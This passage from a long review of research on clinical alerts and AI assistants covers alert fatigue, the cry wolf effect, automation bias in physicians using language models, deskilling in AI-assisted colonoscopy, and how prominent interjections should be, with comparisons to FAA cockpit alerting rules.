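Interviews suggest that both happen. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors considered a large number of alerts a problem only when they were repetitive, irrelevant or simultaneous, which fits the New York results. But some also said they had become desensitised. One doctor started reading alerts properly after a change of role or a mistake, then went back to clicking through them once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

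Newton and colleagues distinguish three experiences that people tend to call alert fatigue. Sometimes doctors don't notice an alert, sometimes they recognise it from its title or layout and dismiss it without reading the rest, and sometimes they have to work hard to understand it. The doctors found the last of these tiring, but many regarded quick dismissal as efficient and didn't feel fatigued by it. Quick dismissal may be less safe than it feels, since alerts about allergies and drug interactions often look alike. Response times are also hard to interpret, because a doctor who takes 20 seconds over an alert may be considering it carefully or struggling to make sense of it.

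Doctors don't act on some alerts even though they believe them. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of general practitioners. One GP described working through three or four of the six or seven reminders in a consultation, then leaving one about anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, because it would have taken another five or ten minutes. A more accurate alert wouldn't have helped, because the GP would still have needed that time to act on it. Other GPs valued reminders that they dismissed, since even a moment's thought might be useful, but a log would record both cases as overrides.

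Junior doctors in the study by Newton et al. learned which alerts to skip by watching colleagues click through them, and gave low priority to alerts sent to a whole team. They also received pages, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages. A new assistant's interruptions add to these, so a frequency that seems modest on its own may still be too much.

### The cry wolf effect

Even a few false alerts could do harm through the cry wolf effect, in which people respond less to a true alarm because earlier ones were false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a computer task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. Psychologists call this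 probability matching, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may do it too.

Probability matching is a poor strategy. If 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 25% of them, they make the right choice 62.5% of the time and miss three quarters of the real problems. They would be right 75% of the time if they ignored every alarm. If missing a true alarm is far worse than checking a false one, they should respond to every alarm.

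Nurses seem to respond to patient monitors in a similar way. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. When false alarms were frequent, staff sometimes ignored them or switched them off. But these studies can't isolate the cry wolf effect, because a device that raises many false alarms also raises many alarms in total.

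The best-known counter-evidence comes from air traffic control, where radar software warns controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined records of about 500 of these warnings from US control centres and found that a little under half were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning appeared.

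The most plausible reason the two results differ is that the controllers could see the aircraft and judge the danger, whereas the students had little information besides the alarm. The physicians in Seoul fall somewhere in between. Their overall response rate matched the share of appropriate alerts, about 7%, as probability matching predicts. But if they had been choosing at random at that rate, they would have heeded about two of the 28 appropriate alerts. They heeded 13, and at most 14 of the 354 inappropriate ones. They were clearly using what they knew about the patient, though not well enough to heed the other 15 appropriate alerts. On this reading, false alerts do the most harm when the expert has no quick way to check them.

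### Listening for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

A dispatcher on an emergency call has few ways to check an alert, since the patient is out of sight and the caller may be panicking. In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the dispatcher has to recognise this quickly to talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise it. The trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019, before the current generation of language models. The software converted speech to text and re-estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the software either showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or logged the alert without showing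 it, chosen at random.

The software flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests among 169,049 calls, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But showing dispatchers the alerts changed little. Among confirmed arrests that the software had flagged, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes either way. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition rates, calculated from those counts, runs from roughly 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the trial can't exclude a useful effect.

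Dispatchers had little room to improve. The main comparison included only arrests that the software had caught, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those without help. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10 percentage points, but the gain would have been 9.5 points even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert.

The alerts also came only slightly early. Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 22 seconds after an alert the software hid from them, and 20 seconds after one it showed them. Those seconds matter in a cardiac arrest, but dispatchers seem to have used them to finish their own assessment. They had reason to want confirmation, because heeding the alert meant immediately sending an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle.

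Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct, because fewer than 1% of calls concerned a cardiac arrest. The software raised no alert on 97.4% of the other calls, but the rest still produced most of the alerts. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert in both groups would have led to the recognition of 54 more arrests and to 1,519 more full emergency responses. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest, a ratio an ambulance service might reasonably accept or reject.

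The number of alerts is an unlikely explanation, since dispatchers saw only 2,581 in 16 months, or about five a day across the whole centre. The cry wolf effect is more plausible because more than four in five of those alerts were false, but the trial didn't vary the share of false alerts and so can't confirm it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the software didn't explain its predictions. Dispatchers therefore couldn't tell whether it had picked up a telling phrase or misheard the caller. Blomberg and colleagues also regretted not training the dispatchers more. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and improved on calls without alerts, which would have made the alerts look less useful.

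Software with today's speech recognition could probably raise fewer false alerts and explain its alerts. That would make them easier to trust, but it wouldn't help with cardiac arrests that dispatchers were about to recognise anyway. The largest gains would come from alerting dispatchers to arrests they would otherwise miss.

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, and together they showed no consistent improvement. Eleven studies developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of the eleven tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or measured its calibration.

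Emergency services have adopted AI regardless. Constantin (2026) reported in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that the city's fire department has used software from the company Corti on all its medical emergency calls since December 2023. The department did not tell the public or put the software through the review that the city's surveillance law provides for. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo had warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, and experts now want the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. In a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications, respondents wanted AI to begin with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, according to Carey's *Survey: 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI* (2026).

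## Following wrong advice and trusting silence

The Copenhagen dispatchers mostly finished their own assessment before acting on an alert. Automation bias is the opposite problem and leads to two kinds of error.

Suppose the assistant misreads the old clinic letter and warns that a patient has Parkinson's disease when they don't. The physician then withholds metoclopramide from someone who needed it. Now suppose the patient does have Parkinson's disease, but the assistant overlooks the letter and shows nothing. The physician, who would normally have checked the history, takes the silence as reassurance and signs the order. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual names for these errors. Following incorrect advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem that the aid did not flag is an error of omission. Omission errors are harder to measure. If the physician would not have checked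 the history anyway, the silence did no harm, so researchers need to know what the expert would have done without the assistant.

The standard explanation is about attention. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automation bias and complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency means that people stop properly checking a system they are supposed to monitor. It appears when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Looking away from what a machine seems to be handling is often sensible, which may be why the habit persists. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training did not eliminate them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is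 normal. An assistant that shows nothing, or a green light, gives much the same message. In Nairobi clinics, some errors remained where an assistant showed green.

Estimates of how often clinicians follow a computer's wrong advice vary. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, which documented automation bias mainly in clinical decision support. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a finding that clinicians dropped their own correct decision to follow a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. It also cites a study in which wrong prescribing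 alerts increased the overall number of prescribing errors.

### Responding to alerts and to silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to take the action an alert calls for. Reliance is the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. In theory, compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are right, and reliance on the share of silences that are right. False alerts would therefore reduce compliance, and missed problems would reduce reliance.

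Dixon and Wickens tested this with people who flew simulated drones, searched for targets and watched for system faults with the help of an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the faults, as the theory predicts. Misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, presumably because people didn't trust the aid's silence and kept checking for faults themselves.

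Later experiments found that the split was only partial. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. In another experiment, with aids that were right between 55% and 100% of the time, each kind of error lowered both responses, though false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. False alarms may lower reliance as well as compliance because they are easy to notice and so damage trust in the whole system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that how much people depend on an aid may change with how obvious its errors are.

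This matters for experts because an assistant's misses are rarely obvious to them. In the earlier example, the detector's strict setting made far more of the alerts right. But when the detector stayed silent, there was an error one time in 122, compared with one in 442 under the loose setting. The expert would soon notice that the alerts had improved, but would be unlikely to notice that silence had become less safe, because it would still be right more than 99% of the time.

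### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

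| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These results compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each group's gap in accuracy may come from the help that right suggestions gave. On the other hand, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which should have made the radiologists warier than they would be of a good commercial product.

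In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline, while correct ones helped a great deal, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Junior trainees and non-specialists are also more likely to agree with wrong output, which fits the mammography results.

### Wrong advice from language models

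*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

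The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The recommendations were wrong in only half of their cases, so if the errors affected only those cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. Physicians with flawed recommendations got the first-choice diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The training had covered critical evaluation of AI output but did not prevent this. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

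The physicians in that trial chose whether to look at the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested something closer to an interjection. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and updated a list of possible diagnoses as they talked. The physician could see the list in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the software produced the list but kept it hidden.

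Physicians who saw the list included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for those who didn't. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who couldn't see it gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), presumably because some cases mislead both people and language models. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 points in the assistant's favour to 37 against it. Even if the 17 points are real, counting every agreement with wrong advice as automation bias would overstate the assistant's influence about threefold.

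The assistant also seemed to lower accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter of cases, where experts need help least. Cusacovich and colleagues defined the easiest cases as those that unassisted physicians got right most often. Some cases will therefore have counted as easy because those physicians were lucky, which makes the result weaker than it looks. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

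In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what persuades physicians to change their minds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without seeing the advice, so the advice may not account for the whole gain.

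In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Those 17 are 35% of the decisions in which wrong advice could do this kind of harm but 2.3% of all decisions, so an estimate of automation bias depends heavily on its denominator.

Physicians' decisions differed most by whether they thought a cited source supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions if they thought at least one source supported the model, and in 2 of 25 if they thought none did. When the model was right, they corrected their own mistakes 77% of the time if they saw support and 34% if they didn't. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support in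 the source, so these figures don't show how much the citation itself changed anyone's mind.

Following AI advice can introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The introduced errors made up about 7% of assisted estimates with or without time pressure, but time pressure appeared to make them larger.

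Experts also have less to gain from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's suggestions improved diagnosis among less experienced physicians but not among specialists, and that biased output sharply reduced the gains. A wrong suggestion can still mislead an expert who already knows the answer.

### Finding polyps without AI

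Over-trust could also make experts miss more when the assistant is off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

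In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

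But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may look more quickly. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

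The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, though that difference could be chance. If doctors had simply come to depend on the software, it should have made up for their lapses when it was on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. A change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern.

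Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which after adjustment was no different from the starting rate.

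Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after the software had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps doctors look less carefully for as long as they use AI, then recover when they stop. The second study fits this explanation less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed a single centre that had the software in half its rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline during that time, though doctors may have improved for other reasons, which could have hidden a small loss. Together, the studies make a lasting loss of skill look unlikely over these periods, but a temporary loss of vigilance remains possible.

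Some experimental evidence supports that. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The second result is what we would expect if people trusted the AI's silence.

### Whether better alerts make rare errors worse

Designers usually respond to alert fatigue by making alerts fewer and more accurate, which should make experts more likely to follow them. If false alarms also make experts trust the assistant's silence less, as in the experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, removing them should increase that trust. The remaining wrong alerts and misses would be rarer, but each would be more likely to do harm.

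In the earlier example, an expert who wrongly follows 5% of the 9.8 false alerts per 100 decisions under the loose setting spoils about 0.5 decisions. Under the strict setting, with only about 1.2 false alerts, the expert would have to follow about 40% of them to spoil as many. That is a large increase, but the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up right answers at almost that rate.

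Trusting silence would also have to change the expert's behaviour a great deal to cancel the assistant's benefit. The strict detector catches 60% of errors, and if the expert heeds 80% of the correct alerts, it prevents 48% of their errors. Reliance would therefore have to raise the expert's own error rate from 2% to about 3.8%. A smaller rise would still leave patients better off on average, but the additional errors would be ones the assistant can't detect, and the expert would make more errors whenever the assistant was unavailable than they did before they had it.

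It is reasonable to infer that fewer and better interjections make each remaining error more dangerous, but nobody has tested this directly in experts using language models. Several findings suggest it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists a generally reliable system among the conditions in which people are least likely to catch errors. NASA training slides describe a similar pattern, in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. A direct test would give experts assistants of different accuracy or frequency and then introduce the same rare error. None of the language-model studies above did this. The trial in Pakistan, for example, compared error-free advice with advice that was wrong in half the cases, and an assistant in use would ideally be wrong much less often.

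Leaving false alerts in place would be a poor way to keep experts wary, because those who find the alerts distracting may switch the assistant off and lose its benefits. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used polyp-detection software. Doctors early in their careers often responded to every alert, and those in mid-career tended to use the software as a backup to their own inspection. Most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because the frequent alerts distracted them. Some studies cited in the paper counted 26 or 27 false markings per colonoscopy. The differences between career stages are tentative because there were so few interviews.

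### Reducing over-trust

*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking for the expert's own judgement before showing the assistant's reduces over-reliance. But Chanda and colleagues' physicians and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all answered first, and some still abandoned correct answers. In a 2026 randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

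If stating a judgement takes 15 seconds, asking experts for one at every decision would take 25 minutes per 100 decisions, while the alerts in the earlier example saved only about 17 minutes. Asking only when the assistant is about to warn would take about 36 seconds under the strict setting, but experts would soon learn that the question means the assistant has found something. In prescribing, the physician's order already records a judgement, so an assistant that waits until the order is complete gets much of the benefit without asking.

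Another remedy is to show how far to trust each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians who had trained in the use of AI. All diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, coloured green, yellow or red like a traffic light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

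That is a useful gain from cues that take only a glance, but the trial tested both together, so it can't show which one worked. The ratings may also work less well on mistakes that a language model makes by itself. Other models can often recognise a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but they may share a language model's own mistake, and the physician would then see a green light beside wrong advice.

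Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. This fits the results for citations. A dated quotation from the patient's clinic letter takes a moment to check, but checking a fluent argument about a rare disease may take longer than making the decision without it.

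Experiments in flight simulators give some support to accountability and instruction. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, reports that holding people in these experiments responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, while having them work in crews did not. People also did better after researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan, who had much longer training, so instruction is probably worth giving but not enough by itself.

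User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an assistant is working well. Physicians in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues rated their assistant 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.5 for satisfaction, although it lengthened consultations by 35 seconds, or 10.7%, and may have led them to adopt some of its wrong diagnoses.

Regular work without the assistant may not be enough to prevent loss of vigilance. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes returning control to the operator from time to time as a well-established way to prevent complacency. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate on those days fell. If AI caused the fall, the days without it did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution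 to deskilling yet.

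## How prominent an interjection should be

An expert can't act on an interjection they never notice, so a more prominent one should do more good when it is right. It is also more disruptive when the expert doesn't need it. Designers can separately control how quickly the expert notices an interjection and how much the expert must do before continuing.

| Form | What it costs an expert who doesn't need it |
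|---|---|
| Icon at the edge of the screen | A glance, or nothing if they don't notice it |
| Note in a side panel | Some screen space, and a few seconds if they read it |
| Sound | A moment's distraction for everyone in earshot |
| Speech | Several seconds in which it is hard to listen to anyone else |
| Pop-up | The time to read it, dismiss it and find their place again |
| Hard stop | The time to change the order or obtain an exception, while the patient may be waiting |

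Icons, notes, sounds and speech are passive alerts, because the expert can keep working without responding. Pop-ups and hard stops are interruptive, because the expert has to respond before continuing. The expert can dismiss a pop-up with a click, but a hard stop blocks the action until the expert changes it or gets an exception.

The earlier rule for when to speak can also help choose the form. Suppose a note beside the metoclopramide order takes 0.1 minutes of the physician's time, and physicians heed 40% of notes about real problems, slightly below the rate in Seoul, where the alerts took roughly this form. A pop-up takes 1 minute, and physicians heed 80%. If preventing the mistake is worth 20 minutes, the note is worth showing once the chance of a real problem passes 1.25%. The pop-up is better than silence above 6.25%, but better than the note only above 11.25%.

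A hard stop is harder to justify. If it takes 5 minutes and physicians heed 95% of them, it adds at most 3 minutes of benefit over the pop-up but takes 4 minutes longer, so it isn't worth using for this mistake even when the assistant is certain. If preventing the mistake were worth 200 minutes, the hard stop would be better than the pop-up whenever the assistant was more than about 13% sure the order was a mistake. All these times are invented, and they leave out any harm from delaying a correct order.

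### Matching salience to usefulness

*Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption* (Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere, 2007) tested the idea that more useful interjections should attract attention more strongly. The researchers measured a signal's attentional draw by how long people took to notice it. Twelve people played a card-matching game or edited a table of numbers while an icon in the corner of the screen changed in one of ten ways. On average, they took 9.3 seconds to notice a yellow exclamation mark on the icon, 3.4 seconds to notice the icon slowly growing and shrinking, and 1.2 seconds to notice a copy of the icon following the mouse pointer.

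In a second experiment, 24 other people played the card game and received 15 hints in 17 minutes. The best hints showed five matching pairs. Middling hints pointed out a possible pair and were right 40% of the time, and useless ones were remarks about things like the weather. In one session, the signal depended on how useful the hint was. The icon followed the pointer for the best hints, grew and shrank for middling ones, and showed an exclamation mark for useless ones. In another session, it grew and shrank for every hint. A third session had no hints. Nobody told the players that the signals meant anything.

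Gluck and colleagues excluded four players who had missed too many hints. The other 20 found the hints less annoying and more helpful in the matched session than in the uniform one, although both sessions had the same mix of hints. Fifteen preferred the matched session, three preferred the uniform one and two preferred no hints. But matching did not significantly change how many pairs they found or how hard they felt they had worked. The experiment supports matching signals to make interjections more acceptable, but not to improve the work.

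It also suggests that people judge a signal by what it leads to. In the first experiment, the signals carried no information, and 82% of people ranked the icon that followed the pointer as the most annoying. In the second, the icon announced the best hints, and 35% volunteered that they liked it.

About 40% of the players worked out the pattern and used it to skip useless hints. This helps when the ranking is right, as it was here because the researchers wrote the hints. But an assistant has to estimate how useful each interjection is, and if it signals a serious problem quietly, experts who have learned its pattern are likely to skip it. Some players never trusted the pattern and kept checking the quiet signal, so it saved them little. An assistant that can recognise a useless remark should leave it out.

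### Warnings, cautions and advisories

US law requires the prominence of an alert in an airliner cockpit to match its urgency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sets out three categories of alert. One of these, a warning, is for "conditions that require immediate flightcrew awareness and immediate flightcrew response". The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) gives manufacturers detailed guidance on meeting the rule.

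| Category | When the crew must know | When they must respond | Colour | How it reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two senses |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | Not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Usually sight alone |

Alerts that use two senses usually use sight and hearing, though a vibration can replace either. The FAA advises manufacturers to use one tone for all warnings, another for all cautions and no general tone for advisories, which should appear where pilots regularly look. It also recommends fewer than ten distinct tones in total. Some dangers, such as flying towards the ground, leave the crew no time to find out what a tone means, so a voice tells them what is wrong or what to do ("pull up"). Only one alert should sound at a time, and a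 more urgent one can cut off a less urgent one.

The rule limits other uses of red, amber and yellow so that the colours stay effective. Advisories can't be green because green usually means all is normal, much as it does in the green, yellow and red scheme of an assistant used in Nairobi clinics.

The FAA also tells manufacturers to hold back a cockpit alert if distracting the crew could be dangerous, if the crew doesn't need the information, or if a single message can replace several alerts. When two hydraulic systems fail, for example, the crew should see one message about both, because the procedure differs from the one for a single failure. Manufacturers can also hold back alerts during particular phases of flight, such as take-off and landing, if analyses and tests show that this doesn't reduce safety. A hospital could similarly hold back vaccine reminders during a resuscitation.

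If a cockpit alerting system malfunctions and its noise or lights interfere with flying, the rule requires that the crew have a way to suppress them, but not one they could use by accident or out of habit. The display must then show clearly that the alert is off. By contrast, a hospital pop-up is easy to dismiss out of habit and may leave nothing on the screen afterwards.

The FAA bases its guidance on its own and the industry's extensive experience of certifying aircraft, but that experience doesn't show how much the three categories improve safety. Even a well-organised system can produce too many alerts. The FAA (2013) describes a design in which every sound follows the manufacturer's alerting philosophy but the number of sounds is still unacceptable. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that pilots who fly low sometimes silence the terrain warning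 because it becomes a nuisance, which can lead to their flying into the ground. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reports that control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because of its frequent false alarms, and that a 1997 plane crash was attributed to this.

The cockpit categories rank alerts by urgency and ignore how likely each one is to be right, so an assistant can't copy them directly. By urgency alone, the metoclopramide alert would be a caution, because the physician should know before signing but the patient is in no danger until the first dose. But if the only evidence is an ambiguous sentence in an old letter, a note may be enough. The assistant should consider both urgency and likelihood, and use a less prominent form when it is unsure, unless a missed problem would be very serious.

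### Pop-ups and passive alerts in hospitals

Hospitals rely heavily on pop-ups for medication alerts. Pop-ups made up 83% of the designs in Hussain and colleagues' review of 39 articles published from 2007 to 2017, but prescribers changed their prescriptions less often in response to them than to other designs.

This doesn't show that the same alert would work better as a quiet note. Only seven studies of alternatives measured acceptance in a comparable way. In four, the software alerted pharmacists; in two, the advice came by fax or post; and in one, the prescriber had to start the check. Hussain and colleagues found that only one kind of change appeared to raise acceptance by prescribers: tailoring alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some to pharmacists. A pharmacist can discard an irrelevant alert before it reaches the prescriber and explain a relevant one over the phone.

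Although some hospitals have reported gains, sorting alerts into tiers by risk did not appear to raise acceptance across the studies, possibly because many tiered systems change only the label or colour. If a low-risk alert still opens a pop-up, the prescriber has to dismiss it just like a high-risk one. In the cockpit, by contrast, lower-category alerts are also less intrusive.

Prescribers may also act on pop-ups more often than their clicks indicate. Three articles in the review measured acceptance both by counting clicks in the pop-up and by checking patients' records for later changes. Acceptance was higher in the records each time: 41% rather than 26%, 66% rather than 40%, and 47% rather than 18%. Some prescribers dismiss an alert and then change the order another way. The similar check in Seoul found more overrides instead, so click counts can either understate or overstate acceptance.

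*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, reports results separately for interruptive and passive alerts. Interruptive alerts improved prescribing in 8 of 12 randomised trials and in 38 of 43 weaker studies, which compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced the alert or tracked prescribing over time. Passive alerts improved prescribing in all four of the weaker studies that tested them, but none of the randomised trials tested one. Four out of four is thin evidence, because even if passive alerts succeeded only as often as interruptive ones did in the weaker studies, all four would still succeed about 60% of the time. Most studies of both kinds fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria. The results are a reason to try passive alerts, but they don't show that passive alerts work as well as interruptive ones.

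Pop-ups can also change what clinicians do without helping patients. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss because it causes no symptoms. For a random half of the patients, clinicians who could write orders saw a pop-up about the condition whenever they opened the record. They could agree or disagree, and either response silenced the alert for that clinician for 48 hours. For the other patients, the software logged the alert without showing it. There were about 38 alerts per patient, counting both shown and hidden ones.

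Clinicians noticed the pop-ups. They recorded kidney injury for 70.0% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63.0% of the others, and ordered slightly more intravenous fluids and urine tests. But 21.3% of patients in the alert group had their kidney injury worsen, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the others.

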